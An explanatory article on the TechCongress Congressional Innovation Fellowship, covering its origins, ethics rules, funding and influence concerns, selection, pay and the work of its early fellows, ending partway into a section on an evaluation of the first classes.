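# The TechCongress Congressional Innovation Fellowship: design, cohorts and placements

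## Why Congress takes in outside technologists, and how TechCongress began

The Congressional Innovation Fellowship places engineers, data scientists, security specialists and other technologists on the staffs of members and committees of the US Congress, usually for about a year. TechCongress, a nonprofit that runs only fellowships of this kind, pays the fellows, and the host office directs their work. Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026) put the number of people placed so far at 140. The 2026 class, the sixteenth, has 15 members, according to TechCongress' *Where They're Serving*. The name "Congressional Innovation Fellowship" can refer to the whole programme or only to the shorter, early-career track. The mid-career track is called the Senior Congressional Innovation Fellowship.

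### A legislature of generalists

Congress has 535 voting members, 100 in the Senate and 435 in the House, and each runs a personal office and decides whom to hire. Travis Moore, who founded TechCongress, called these offices "535 small businesses" in New America's *Bringing Tech Talent to the Halls of Congress* (2021). A representative may employ up to 18 permanent staff, several of whom usually work with constituents in the home district. That leaves a handful of people in Washington to handle legislation, each covering several subjects. The aide who covers telecommunications, for example, may also cover agriculture and veterans.

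Committees do the more detailed work of holding hearings, rewriting bills within their jurisdiction and questioning federal agencies. The chamber's majority party chairs each committee and hires the majority staff, while the minority party has its own staff. Committee staff can specialise more than personal-office staff, but technical questions often cut across committee jurisdictions. One senior aide told David Shorr, who evaluated the early classes in *TechCongress and Public Interest Technology* (2018), that driverless cars alone involve transportation, radio spectrum, automotive engineering and traffic safety.

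Moore ran into this as legislative director for Henry Waxman, a California Democrat who had chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee. He had to work out Waxman's position on the Cyber Intelligence Sharing and Protection Act, a bill on how companies and the government could share data about cyber threats. He told Politico that nobody in Congress could answer his technical questions, so he went to a big technology company, which made him "deeply uncomfortable" (Brendan Bordelon, *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants*, 2023).

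Company lobbyists still offer busy congressional aides, among other things, clear explanations of how a technology works. Meta spent $26 million on lobbying in 2025 and Google spent $16.5 million, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*.

### The office that closed in 1995

Congress once had its own technical advisers. It created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972, largely because members felt outmatched by executive branch experts. Over more than two decades, the office produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other studies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020). Committee leaders requested the studies, and a board of legislators balanced between the parties approved them. In 1995, amid a wider drive to shrink government, Congress stopped funding the office. It then cost about $22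 million a year, according to Transformer.

The office's critics argued, with some reason, that its studies took too long for the pace of legislation, that some were biased, and that other bodies already did similar work. Congress never repealed the law that created the office, so it could reopen it by appropriating money and reappointing the boards. The House proposed $6 million for this in 2019, but the final spending act left it out.

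The partial replacement is in the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the agency that audits federal spending for Congress. GAO produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019, then set up a dedicated science and technology team with 49 staff and a plan to reach 140. Transformer reported in 2026 that the team had passed 100. Kevin Kosar, who studies Congress at the American Enterprise Institute, called it "better than nothing" but not a one-for-one replacement.

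Moore, like many others, blames the 1995 closure of the Office of Technology Assessment for much of today's shortage. He is probably right about Congress as a whole, but the explanation fits his own story less well. The office mostly wrote studies for committees, rather than providing a colleague on hand who could read a bill that afternoon and say which paragraph would not work. A fellow does roughly that job, which comes closer to answering the old complaint about slowness than to replacing the office.

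### From crowdfunding to a first class

Moore modelled TechCongress on the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's Health Policy Fellows program, which brings medical professionals to Capitol Hill for a year. He thought Congress already staffed health care decently.

TechCongress started with little money. It still thanks by name a little over a hundred people who gave to a crowdfunding campaign in June 2015, and it credits a quick grant from the Shuttleworth Foundation that summer with keeping it running while it did its research. New America, a Washington think tank, housed the project in its Open Technology Institute, and Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, provided seed money. In January 2016, New America's *TechCongress Announces First Class of Congressional Innovation Fellows* (2016) introduced two fellows, a former Microsoft privacy specialist and an analyst of Chinese cyber operations,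 for terms of nine months. More than 200 people had applied in three weeks. TechCongress later left New America, and Moore told Bordelon at the end of 2023 that it had been an independent nonprofit for two years.

### Lend an expert, and the office will hire one

Moore did not mean to supply Congress with free experts for ever. Shorr set out the reasoning in 2018, and it runs as a chain:

1. An office with nobody technical on its staff gets a fellow at no cost to its budget.
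2. The fellow does ordinary staff work, such as drafting letters, preparing hearings and sitting in on meetings with lobbyists, and the member and senior aides see what technical knowledge adds.
3. When the term ends, the office hires the fellow or creates a post for someone similar.
4. As more offices do this, Congress builds up expertise that it pays for and keeps.

The program's second aim is for fellows who leave Congress to bring an understanding of government to agencies and companies. But TechCongress considered it the clearest success when a host office kept its fellow as permanent staff. This had happened twice by the time of the evaluation.

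The third step is the weakest, because an office can be persuaded and still have no money. Moore told Bordelon that two-thirds of fellows would like to stay in Congress and just under a third are able to. An aide to Senator Ron Wyden, whose office has hosted fellows from several programmes, said better funding for staff "would reduce the need for fellowships". Kosar argued that fellows mostly leave within a year or two, so the institution never accumulates what they know. A steady supply of free experts may also make it easier for Congress to put off paying for its own, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-centre technology policy group, accepts much of this but still regards programmes like TechCongress as a valuable stopgap.

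### Who may pay a person who works for Congress

It seems odd for a private body to pay someone who drafts letters for a senator, and the House forbids most versions of this arrangement. Since 1977 its rules have barred "unofficial office accounts", which are private money that supplements a member's official budget. The commission that proposed the ban wanted a "wall" between official and private funds, and the House ethics committee at the time decided that donated labour breached it as donated cash did.

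The House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022) makes an exception for fellowships. An office may accept a fellow if the programme primarily benefits the fellow's education, rather than the office, and gives no undue advantage to special interests. The sponsor must have no affiliation with a congressional office. Members may choose their fellows but may not raise money for a programme that places fellows with them. The office must not assign duties that would benefit the sponsor, directly or indirectly, beyond broadening the fellow's knowledge. In the manual's example, the House Science Committee may accept a scientist for a year while her employer, a drug company, pays her, provided she does not work on legislation that would directly benefit the company.

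TechCongress fits these rules a little awkwardly. The committee defines a fellow as someone in a mid-career programme whose employer keeps paying the usual salary, whereas TechCongress pays a stipend to people who have mostly left their jobs, some of them early in their careers. This difference seems harmless, since the manual also allows participants paid by a third-party sponsor. The educational test matters more, because the exception is for programmes that mainly help the fellow, and TechCongress was founded because Congress needed help. TechCongress' own materials tend to emphasise what the fellow gains. *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections* (Khan, 2026), written for the organisation, likens the fellowship to a master's degree in Congress, and *Application & Fellowship Resources* defines a successful fellow more by what he or she learns than by output. The fellowship can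 serve both purposes, but a programme that advertised only its legislative results would be describing an arrangement the House prohibits.

According to Senate Ethics Committee guidance (2021), the supervising senator judges whether a programme is primarily educational. The Senate also requires disclosure of outside pay, which the House did not when watchdogs last pressed it to. Senate Rule 41, reproduced in *How Congress Works*, covers anyone who works for a Senate office for more than four weeks while paid by an outside source. The supervisor must report who pays that person and how much, at the start, every quarter and at the end.

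### The funders

TechCongress depends on foundation grants. The Packard Foundation's *TechCongress Foundation* lists two grants of $450,000 each for general support, one from 2023 over 36 months and one from 2026 over 40 months. The Knight Foundation has given more, with grants of $1 million in 2018 and $2.25 million in 2022, according to an outside directory, the Civic Tech Field Guide's *Building 21st Century Government with Technology Talent* (2021). Moore has also named the Ford Foundation as a supporter. Two other foundations profile TechCongress on their sites, the Siegel Family Endowment in *TechCongress* (2023) and Democracy Fund in *TechCongress Foundation*.

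### Whether donors buy influence

An expert who costs a congressional office nothing may also serve the interests of whoever pays the expert. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, drew an analogy for Bordelon, saying that most people would object if large banks funded staff on the Banking Committee.

The press raised this objection in 2023, mainly about programmes other than TechCongress. In October Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, about the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Open Philanthropy, a funder concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, had ties to the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic. It had set aside nearly $3 million for Horizon's first fellows, some of whom went to senators then writing AI bills. The article mentioned TechCongress only because Horizon and Open Philanthropy pointed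 to it as another group that pays for fellows. The Washington Examiner's later *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* was also about Horizon.

Bordelon's December 2023 article was mainly about six AI fellows whom the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) had placed in Senate offices. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supplied about 35 percent of their funding. The article also reported that Hoffman had given TechCongress seed funding, that Moore said the organisation had since shed its ties to tech money, and that TechCongress fellows were in offices working on AI policy. None of these articles reported that an AI company or Open Philanthropy was paying for TechCongress fellows, or that a TechCongress fellow had done a donor's bidding.

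That does not fully answer the general objection, which applies to any private sponsor. TechCongress's *About Us* responds with a list of safeguards: the organisation takes no corporate money, has no policy positions, and gives funders no say in who becomes a fellow, how fellows train or where they serve. No single funder provides more than 25 percent of the budget. (An undated copy of the text on a jobs site gives 20 percent, so the ceiling has probably risen.) Fellows must also sign a statement that they have no conflicts of interest in their past, present or future work, or in the finances of their partners and dependents. Moore also argues that people who understand technology make Congress a "firmer" check on special interests, because their offices no longer have to take a company's word.

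The absence of policy positions is fairly easy for an outsider to check, since lobbying or published recommendations would leave traces. TechCongress also says that its gift policy is public. The ban on corporate money is harder to check, and it is narrower than it may sound. TechCongress lists free software access from Quorum, which sells tools for tracking legislation, and free legal work from the law firm Wiley Rein. The ban also allows money from foundations built on technology fortunes, such as Packard, whose endowment came from Hewlett-Packard.

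Outsiders largely cannot verify the 25 percent ceiling, because American charities must publish tax returns showing their total revenue but may withhold donors' names. Some grants can still be compared with the total. Packard's first grant averaged $150,000 a year, which is unlikely to have come near the limit. If Knight's 2022 grant ran for three years, it came to $750,000 a year, and TechCongress would have needed an annual budget of at least $3 million to stay within 25 percent, or $3.75 million to stay within 20.

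AAAS and Horizon gave much the same assurance as TechCongress that funders have no say over selection and placement, but outsiders cannot verify it for any of the three programmes. A donor could also influence the choice of subjects without influencing the choice of fellows. Moore said in 2023 that TechCongress avoids fellowships centred on specific technologies, but for its 2027 class it hopes for one or two fellows from climate and energy, government innovation, or science and research. This mild preference may reflect only demand from offices, but if a funder had asked for it, the public would have no easy way to know.

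Official records give an incomplete picture of who pays congressional fellows. Stretton, in *POGO Calls on Congress to Add Safeguards to Congressional Fellowship Programs*, told a House committee during the pandemic that the House kept no records of fellows. The Senate's forms were public, but people could read them only by visiting the records office. About 14 percent of the 442 reports that Senate fellows filed between April 2016 and July 2018 did not name the source of their pay. Forms that name a source can still omit the original funder. POGO found a fellow who listed AAAS as the payer when the money came from an engineers' industry group. A correctly completed form for a TechCongress fellow could likewise name TechCongress and leave out Knight or Packard.

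Fellows submit their conflict statements to TechCongress, not to a public registry. POGO was stricter when it ran its own fellowship in 2018 and 2019. It posted a report for each fellow with the stipend, the term and the supervising office, along with the fellow's agreement not to work on anything that would benefit POGO. Stretton said this caused no undue burden.

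## How fellows are chosen, trained, placed and paid

TechCongress chooses the fellows, and months later congressional offices decide whether to take them on. Applications for the class that starts in January 2027 closed on June 25, 2026, and successful applicants will probably begin working in a congressional office in February or March.

### Two tracks whose names have moved

For that class, the early-career track takes people with two to six years of experience after a first degree and runs from January to October. The mid-career track takes people with eight years or more and runs until the end of December. People with exactly seven years apply for both tracks, and TechCongress decides which one fits and sets the stipend to match. Graduate study and full-time military service count as experience, so people can apply straight after a PhD. Internships do not count, which rules out people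 who have just finished a bachelor's degree.

Applicants must also be US citizens or be eligible for DACA, the federal programme that protects some immigrants who came to the country as children from deportation. This rule was added after the fellowship began. ULearnGo's repost of the 2019 call, *TechCongress Congressional Innovation Fellowship in US Congress, 2019*, instead lists permission to work in the United States and an American bank account.

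TechCongress had a single track in 2016. It later added the Congressional Innovation Scholars programme for people earlier in their careers. NYU ITP's notice *2019 Innovative Scholars Program* (February 2019) called it the "sister program" of the original. The two programmes kept separate classes until January 2022, when they combined for the first time, according to TechCongress' *Announcing Our 2022 Fellows*.

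The new names came into use later that year. An August event listing, Just Tech's *Join the Congressional Innovation Scholars Program* (2022), still used the old name, but by December DemCast (2022) was advertising both tracks under their present names. The change can mislead readers of old class lists, because "Congressional Innovation Fellow" referred to someone on the original track in 2020 but refers to someone on the early-career track in 2026.

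### Who counts as a technologist

Khan recalls that in its early years TechCongress looked for people with degrees or experience in science and engineering. As technology policy spread into housing and health care, it began to take journalists, geneticists, public health researchers and economists too. For the 2026 class it tried out four extra fields: climate, digital service delivery, space and criminal justice. For 2027 it dropped space and criminal justice, broadened the other two and added science and research. Climate now includes energy, from grid upgrades to permits for new infrastructure. Digital service delivery has become part of "government innovation", which also covers civil service hiring and the delivery of benefits such as Medicaid. Science and research covers how the government funds and evaluates science, including clinical trials.

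The widening is smaller than it sounds. TechCongress' *Announcing our 2017 Congressional Innovation Fellows!* (2016) already lists a technology editor from the Economist Intelligence Unit, though she had studied engineering and patented a method for patterning quantum dots. The first climate technology fellow, who joined in 2025, had a computer science degree and had worked on Microsoft's AI platform, according to TechCongress' *Announcing Our 2025 Fellows*. A bigger departure came in January 2021 with Geoffrey Cain, a foreign correspondent who had written a book about Samsung, according to TechCongress' *Announcing Our 2021 Congressional Innovation Fellows*. Throughout, TechCongress has wanted people who can explain technical matters to colleagues without technical training, which it calls "tech translation".

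### The application on paper

Applicants write one essay on their qualifications, another on their motives, and a technology policy memo. They also submit a résumé of at most two pages and the names of two referees, who need not write letters. Someone else may nominate an applicant, and TechCongress pays the nominator $500 if the applicant comes from an underrepresented community and joins the class.

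Applicants may use AI to help with their applications. Khan accepts that a ban would not work and sees some value in AI for brainstorming and for editing, particularly the memo, but says it is noticeable when a model has written the personal answers. A language model can probably do the memo better than any other part, so reviewers presumably now learn less about an applicant from it than they did in 2016, and more from the interviews.

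Reviewers do not see applicants' names. In 2015, Travis Moore, then TechCongress's only employee, used software that hid names during essay review, but he could find no good way to hide them on PDF résumés and asked readers for ideas in TechCongress's *Selections*. TechCongress eventually required applicants to remove their names, photos and LinkedIn addresses from their résumés. For several years, forgetting to do so slightly lowered an applicant's résumé score.

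For the 2027 class, a "technical selection panel" scores each application on motives, qualifications and technical translation, according to TechCongress's *Selection Timeline*. TechCongress's own selection team then chooses whom to interview.

Outsiders used to have a more distinct role. According to TechCongress' *The Congressional Innovation Fellowship Selections Process*, staff and occasional outside reviewers first read every application for the 2021 class. An independent selections board of technologists and congressional experts then ranked the strongest applications, also without seeing names. Staff reviewed the ranking to make sure the group going forward was "broadly representative". The board's separate round continued for the 2022 classes but had ended by the class of June 2023, according to TechCongress' *The Selections Process for our June 2023 Congressional Innovation Fellowship*,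 although a handful of outsiders still helped to score applications. Staff always made the final choice, but the board's independent ranking was a useful check on their judgment. Some version of the board may survive, since TechCongress told applicants on its page for the 2026 class that their forms were with its "selections board".

The published criteria have also changed. The 2021 list included potential for leadership in technology policy. A year later, TechCongress' *The Selections Process for our 2022 Fellowships* replaced this with potential for placement in a congressional office and added "likelihood to stay in Congress after the fellowship ends". The 2023 list kept both. The current list drops both and includes leadership again.

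Selecting people who were likely to stay in Congress made sense for TechCongress, which counted conversions as its clearest successes. It fits less well with the House rule that a fellowship should mainly educate the fellow, and it may have favoured applicants who could live on a congressional salary. TechCongress still tells applicants who hope to remain in Congress that this is "exactly what we're trying to accomplish".

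### Interviews, references and the odds

Candidates whose applications the panel likes have a 20-minute interview about their motives and their ability to explain technology. Those who do well have a 45-minute conversation over Zoom. Candidates get a guide before each. In the cycles up to 2023, interviewers asked everyone the same questions and had to submit their ratings before discussing a candidate. After the interviews, TechCongress checks references, telling candidates beforehand, and makes its offers. Fellows must also sign the conflict-of-interest statement.

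The first selection took 19 days in November 2015. Moore interviewed ten of the 213 applicants for 45 minutes each and made two offers. TechCongress now says selection usually takes eight to ten weeks, but for the 2027 class it aimed to finish by mid-November, about 20 weeks after the deadline. It promises applicants an update every 30 days but gives no individual feedback.

Most applicants are rejected on their written applications. In 2021, typically 30 to 40 people got a first interview, about one in ten of that year's 318 applicants. For the June 2023 class, the usual number was 35 to 40, from a pool of just over 200, and 15 to 20 of those interviewed went on to a second interview. Nine people joined that class, so an applicant who reached the second interview had roughly an even chance of an offer, and perhaps better, since some finalists may have turned one down.

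The table gives the size of each class and, where TechCongress has published the number of applicants, the share who got in. Unlabeled classes are from the original track or mix the two tracks.

| Class | Applicants | Fellows | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 213 | 2 | 0.9% |
| 2017 | nearly 200 | 4 | about 2% |
| 2018 | – | 6 or 7 | – |
| 2019 | – | 8 | – |
| January 2020 | 308 | 6 | 1.9% |
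| Mid-2020 (early-career) | – | 6 | – |
| January 2021 | 318 | 6 | 1.9% |
| June 2021 (early-career) | 277 | 10 | 3.6% |
| January 2022 | over 200 | 10 | under 5% |
| June 2022 | – | 9 | – |
| January 2023 | – | 10 | – |
| June 2023 (early-career) | over 200 | 9 | under 4.5% |
| January 2024 | – | 13 | – |
| January 2025 | – | 14 | – |
| January 2026 | – | 16 arrived, 15 placed | – |

The 2019 figure is from i360Gov's *New TechCongress fellows come from industry defense and government tech roles*, and the January 2020 numbers are from TechCongress' *Announcing the 2020 Congressional Innovation Fellows*. TechCongress' *2021 Congressional Innovation Scholars Program Selections Process* gives the number of early-career applicants in 2021, and TechCongress' *Announcing Our 2021 Congressional Innovation Scholars* names the ten who joined.

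Getting in became easier after 2020, because classes grew while the number of applicants per class fell. It is unclear whether that is still true. TechCongress called the 2025 cycle its most competitive yet, but it had said the same about 2020, and it gave a number only for 2020.

The programme has also shrunk from its peak. It placed about 20 people in 2022 and aimed for 24 in 2023. TechCongress' *Announcing our June 2023 Fellows' Placements* said it would reach that goal by the end of the year, but the two class lists for 2023 include only 19 fellows. TechCongress then dropped the June 2024 class, partly to improve the experience for fellows and partly to test a single, larger January class, according to its *Fellowship Recruitment and Selections*. It has kept the single class, which has not been as large as the two it replaced combined. The target for 2026 was 20. When the Knight Foundation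 renewed its support in 2022, the plan was to add up to 120 fellows by 2026, but only about 73 have joined since.

### How many fellows there have been

TechCongress reported a cumulative total of 109 fellows in 2024, 123 in June 2025 and "nearly 140" in June 2026. These totals are consistent with its cohort sizes, since the 14 fellows of 2025 brought the total to 123 and the 15 placed in offices in 2026 brought it to 138.

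The running totals also include people outside the two main tracks. In 2020 TechCongress ran a one-off Congressional Digital Service Fellowship, which chose four people from over 260 applicants to build digital tools for Congress during the pandemic, according to TechCongress' *Announcing the 2020 Congressional Innovation Scholars and Digital Service Fellows*. That July, TechCongress' *Applications are open for the 2021 Congressional Innovation Fellowship* put the running total at 39. The classes in the table add up to only 32 or 33 by then, so the total reaches 39 only with the four digital service fellows and two or three early Scholars (TechCongress said it had tripled the Scholars programme to reach six in 2020). An early Scholar might also explain why the 2018 class can be counted as either six or seven.

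In 2024, not long after Moore said that TechCongress avoided fellowships centred on specific technologies, it advertised a one-time AI Safety Fellowship, later called the *AI Security Fellowship*, to place several specialists in federal agencies. The named classes add up to 106 people by 2024, three fewer than the published total of 109, and TechCongress says it placed one more person in 2022 than its lists show. The published total can therefore include at most two or three AI fellows, and it may include none.

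Other pages give slightly different totals. The page for 2026 applicants gives "over 119", and TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025) gives 130 in December 2025, although no class had joined since January. Any single total is probably within about seven people of the true number.

### Three weeks of orientation

Fellows arrive in Washington in early January. Orientation lasted two weeks in 2017, according to IAPP's *Kim, Soghoian sign on as TechCongress 2017 Congressional Innovation Fellows*, and now lasts three. TechCongress's account of January 2026 describes what the orientation covers.

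The first week introduced Congress to people who may never have worked near it. Fellows mapped the universities, advocacy groups and other organisations that deal with legislators. They then had sessions on the structure of Congress, committees and their jurisdictions, and how a bill becomes law. They toured the Capitol with fellows from the Horizon Institute, raced LEGO models, and heard from a panel of three alumni, one from the class of 2017.

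In the second week, fellows learned about the work of congressional staff. One former fellow took them through legislation on algorithmic accountability, and another through the effort to pass a national data privacy law. Fellows studied sample memos in a workshop on these short papers, in which staff summarise an issue and recommend a position. They also learned what kinds of letters offices send and receive, and how to plan a committee hearing. Other sessions compared the habits and hierarchies of personal offices with those of committees. Fellows visited the Library of Congress and the Congressional Research Service, whose analysts they would later ask for help. On the last day, two more alumni described a staffer's daily duties and the structure of an oversight hearing.

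In the final days, fellows prepared to find a post by learning how to research offices that might need their skills. On January 29 they met congressional staff at a launch event on Capitol Hill, which Horizon fellows also attended. The guests included staff working on export controls, national security, foreign affairs and the electricity grid. The standard programme also includes visits to academics, civil society groups and technology companies, so that fellows hear competing views before they join an office.

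This is a lot of procedure to cover in three weeks. Most of the teachers were TechCongress staff or former fellows, who are probably the right people to show an engineer how to write a memo that a busy legislative director will read.

### Finding an office

Fellows choose which congressional offices to apply to and which offers to accept. TechCongress arranges interviews with offices that have said they want a fellow and uses its contacts to reach others. It sets aside three weeks for placement, though in 2026 the process ran through February and March. A fellow needs no security clearance, but committees that handle classified material may be reluctant to take someone without one. Once placed, the fellow reports to a senior aide, such as a legislative director or a committee's staff director.

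This freedom is a risk for newcomers, who cannot easily tell a good office from a bad one. According to *TechCongress and Public Interest Technology*, some early fellows landed in dysfunctional offices, and fellows urged Moore and his colleague to give much blunter advice on placements.

TechCongress says that no fellow has ever failed to find a placement. The claim covers 95 fellows, so it probably dates from around the end of 2023. TechCongress' *January 2026 Congressional Innovation Fellows* lists sixteen people, one of them without an office, and the later placement announcement lists fifteen. The sixteenth may have left for reasons unrelated to the search for a placement.

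TechCongress seeks party balance across the class as a whole, without pairing individual fellows, and counts the offices where they work rather than their own politics. For 2026, it set out to recruit ten fellows for Democratic offices and ten for Republican ones. It can't guarantee an even split if fellows and offices choose each other freely, but it can recruit people willing to work for each party and steer them a little during placement. The 2026 split was close, with eight fellows in Democratic offices and six or seven in Republican ones.

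A class split evenly between the parties could still give one party much more useful help. A fellow on a committee's majority staff helps decide which hearings take place, while one on the minority staff mostly responds to those decisions.

### Pay, and who can afford the post

An earlier stipend, apparently for 2020, was $82,400, according to Wikiwand, a copy of Wikipedia. For 2026, TechCongress' *The Senior Congressional Innovation Fellowship* gives $96,750 for the mid-career track. That is 17 percent more, but US consumer prices rose faster over those years. The 2027 figure is $100,600, according to America's Future's *TechCongress Congressional Innovation Fellow* (2026).

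The early-career stipend rose from $73,500 in 2026 to $78,000 in 2027, but both are annual rates for a post that lasts ten months. An early-career fellow in 2027 will receive $6,500 a month, or $65,000 in all, according to TechCongress' *The Congressional Innovation Fellowship*. An optional two-week extension would add about $3,250. Mid-career fellows can extend by a month, which brings their total to about $109,000.

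On top of the stipend, fellows can claim:

- up to $425 a month towards health insurance, which they buy through the same Washington exchange as members of Congress and their staff
- up to $2,000 for moving to Washington and up to $2,000 for the first month's accommodation
- up to $2,000 for official travel, such as a visit to the member's home district
- up to $2,000 for courses and conferences
- $500 for professional clothes

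Fellows also get up to three sessions with a career coach. An early-career fellow who moved to Washington and claimed everything would receive about $12,750 over ten months. Some of this is reimbursed after she spends it, so she would need savings or credit to get through January.

The stipend may be a raise for a new PhD or a junior engineer in local government, but it is probably a steep cut for someone at a large technology company. TechCongress knows what such people can earn, and its AI fellowship in the federal agencies offered $190,000 a year, nearly twice the 2026 stipend for a mid-career fellow in Congress. The allowances remove the cost of moving as a barrier, but they best suit a single person with few commitments. A contribution of $425 a month covers much less of a family's costs, and neither track allows remote work, so a fellow with a partner or children elsewhere must move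 them or live apart.

Job insecurity may be the larger drawback. Most fellows give up a job for a post that ends on a fixed date, and the host office has not promised to hire them. TechCongress holds job-search sessions halfway through the term, but early-career fellows' stipends stop at the end of October, or in mid-November with the extension.

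## The first four classes, 2016 to 2019, and what an evaluation found

The first two fellows worked for different parties in the House. John Costello, the analyst of Chinese cyber operations, joined the Republican majority staff of the House Oversight Committee's information technology subcommittee. JC Cannon, the former Microsoft privacy specialist, joined the Democratic minority staff of the Ways and Means health subcommittee.

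### Stolen personnel files and health records

Costello worked mainly on the committee's investigation of the breach at the Office of Personnel Management, the government's personnel agency. The breach exposed the records of 21.5 million people. According to TechCongress' *What We Learned*, he led the technical review and drafted core sections of an analysis more than 200 pages long. He also helped prepare a hearing on cybersecurity at the Department of Veterans Affairs. When the FBI tried to make Apple unlock an iPhone used in the San Bernardino shooting, he advised on the technical implications. Congressional reports rarely say which aide wrote which pages, so outsiders can confirm that the analysis exists but not how much of it he wrote.

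Cannon worked on standards that would let hospitals, pharmacies and family doctors exchange electronic health records. The 21st Century Cures Act, which became law in December 2016, had a section on these systems. TechCongress says only that he helped the subcommittee navigate the issue, which is plausible for a member of the minority staff. He also spent months on a proposal to give every medical device an identifying number linked to the patient's record, so that if a pacemaker model proved defective, the people who had one could be found. He held more than 100 meetings on the proposal, including with health officials and insurers.

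Cannon described his effect on Congress as "really small ripples" in an interview with Gabrielson for *TechCongress fellowship aims to translate language between tech, legislative communities* (2016). He had prepared a hearing and taken legislation through every step up to its introduction.

Reporters wanted to interview both men during their terms, which put the fellows' offices in an awkward position because congressional staff do not discuss their work with the press. TechCongress decided that fellows should follow the same rule. That is partly why most accounts of the early work come from TechCongress or from fellows writing as they left.

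### A letter about forged email

One piece of work by Christopher Soghoian, a member of the 2017 class, is better documented in public sources. He had been the principal technologist on speech and privacy at the American Civil Liberties Union before he joined the office of Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat.

Email lets a sender put almost any address in the "From" line, so a criminal can send a message that appears to come from the tax authorities. Two older tools help the receiving server spot forgeries: a published list of the servers allowed to send mail for a domain such as irs.gov, and a cryptographic signature added to each message. Neither specifies what the server should do when a message fails the check. DMARC, a standard finalised in 2015, lets the domain's owner choose whether failed messages are delivered, sent to spam or rejected. It also checks that the authenticated domain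 matches the one the reader sees. The owner can also receive reports of attempted forgeries.

In May 2017 only about two percent of federal domains had DMARC, according to CyberScoop's *Wyden urges DHS to adopt secure email authentication protocol*. That summer Wyden wrote to Jeanette Manfra, a senior cybersecurity official at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). He cited a recent campaign of emails that impersonated the Defense Security Service. As ExecutiveGov summarised the letter, Wyden wanted DHS to:

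- check for DMARC in its regular scans of agency networks
- work with the General Services Administration on a central system for collecting the forgery reports
- order agencies to adopt the standard

He also named the 2014 law that gave DHS the power to issue such an order, according to The Hill's *Dem senator wants govt-wide use of email tool to thwart impersonating hackers*. CyberScoop called Soghoian "the driving force" behind Wyden's wider campaign on government security but did not say that Soghoian drafted this letter.

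DHS issued the order, *BOD 18-01*, on October 16, 2017. It gave agencies 90 days to publish a DMARC record, at least in monitoring mode, and a year to start rejecting forged mail. DHS used its scans to track progress and planned to collect the DMARC reports centrally, though in its own cybersecurity centre. This was roughly what Wyden had asked for, and the order also added rules on encrypted mail and secure websites. By July 2018, 81 percent of government domains had enabled DMARC, according to figures from the security firm Agari in eWeek's *US Gov't Outpacing Enterprises in Adopting DMARC Email Security Policy* (2018). Wyden wrote again that August to ask how DHS was using the reports, according to CyberScoop's *Senator asks DHS what it's learning from key email-security measure*.

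The first letter probably hastened a decision that DHS was already close to making. The timing and the close match suggest that it mattered, but Phil Reitinger, who ran the Global Cyber Alliance, told CyberScoop when the letter came out that the government was "already considering broad deployment". The directive's background section cites network scans and the potential for harm as its reasons and does not mention Wyden.

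### The first two hires

Wyden's office kept Soghoian on after his fellowship, and his own website still lists him as the office's senior technologist. Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, hired Sunmin Kim, the former Economist Intelligence Unit editor. She had no experience with the agencies involved when she started working on transport data, and she wrote in *2017 Fellow Reflections* that she spent her first week on the subject reading every report they had published.

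These were the programme's first two conversions, from the six fellows in the 2016 and 2017 classes. Wyden's office needed little persuading, since he had worked on internet law since the 1990s and Soghoian was already well known. Schatz's office, which had already hired one technologist, took another fellow, Allison Hutchings, at no cost in 2019.

Maurice Turner, also in the 2017 class, worked for the Republican majority on the Senate Homeland Security Committee. In another *2017 Fellow Reflections*, he lists work on two hearings and two committee letters, and the lead staff role on a bill about how agencies manage technology. He waited days for news of a bill he had worked on while it sat in the cloakroom, where party staff clear bills for passage. It eventually became law, but he was proudest of a bipartisan letter. He left to work on election security at the Center for Democracy & Technology,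 an advocacy group.

### Three claims of credit

TechCongress made bolder claims in its recruiting material. Its *CALL* (2019) credited fellows with "leading the investigation" into Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy that exploited Facebook users' data, and with passing a landmark open data bill. In a notice that summer, Travis Moore also credited them with the investigation of the breach at the credit bureau Equifax. Neither text names the fellows responsible.

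The data bill was the OPEN Government Data Act, which makes government data easier to get in machine-readable form. Schatz and three other legislators introduced it in April 2016, according to the industry group Data Coalition (2016). The Senate passed it that December, as the technology think tank ITIF (2016) noted, but the session ended before it became law. Its sponsors reintroduced it in the next Congress, and it passed on December 31, 2018, according to George Mason University.

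To say that fellows "passed" the bill overstates what any of them did. Kim is the obvious one to share the credit, because she worked for one of the sponsors, and she may well have helped in the later stages. But the bill had already passed the Senate once before she arrived in 2017, and she was on Schatz's payroll by the time it finally passed. TechCongress' *Sunmin Kim* describes her fellowship as work on transport data and self-driving cars.

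On Cambridge Analytica, *CALL* links to a Wall Street Journal article about the man who harvested the Facebook data. A Senate Commerce subcommittee, chaired by Republican Jerry Moran, held a hearing on the affair in June 2018 (U.S. Senate, *Cambridge Analytica and Other Facebook Partners*, 2018). Two Democrats who had fellows that year, Richard Blumenthal and Tom Udall, attended. Blumenthal's fellow was Collin Anderson, who worked on cybersecurity and international human rights, according to TechCongress' *Collin Anderson*. A fellow in a minority senator's personal office could have written excellent questions for that hearing, but the committee's own staff would normally lead the investigation.

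The Equifax claim has the weakest support. Turner wrote about tracking data breaches, and James Gimbi, a 2018 fellow with the Kentucky Republican Rand Paul, wrote about breach policy, but neither mentions Equifax.

*CALL* says that Katherine Pratt, a doctoral student who became the first Congressional Innovation Scholar in 2018, helped Representative Suzan DelBene introduce a comprehensive privacy bill, but it does not say that the bill passed.

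### What David Shorr's interviews found

In early 2018 TechCongress used Ford Foundation money to commission an evaluation of its first three classes from David Shorr, according to the introduction to his *Our first three years*. He published the results that August. He interviewed ten fellows: both from 2016, three from 2017 and five who were then serving. He waited until the serving fellows' third month so that they would have something to report. He also interviewed seven senior aides who had supervised fellows, four of them Democrats and three Republicans.

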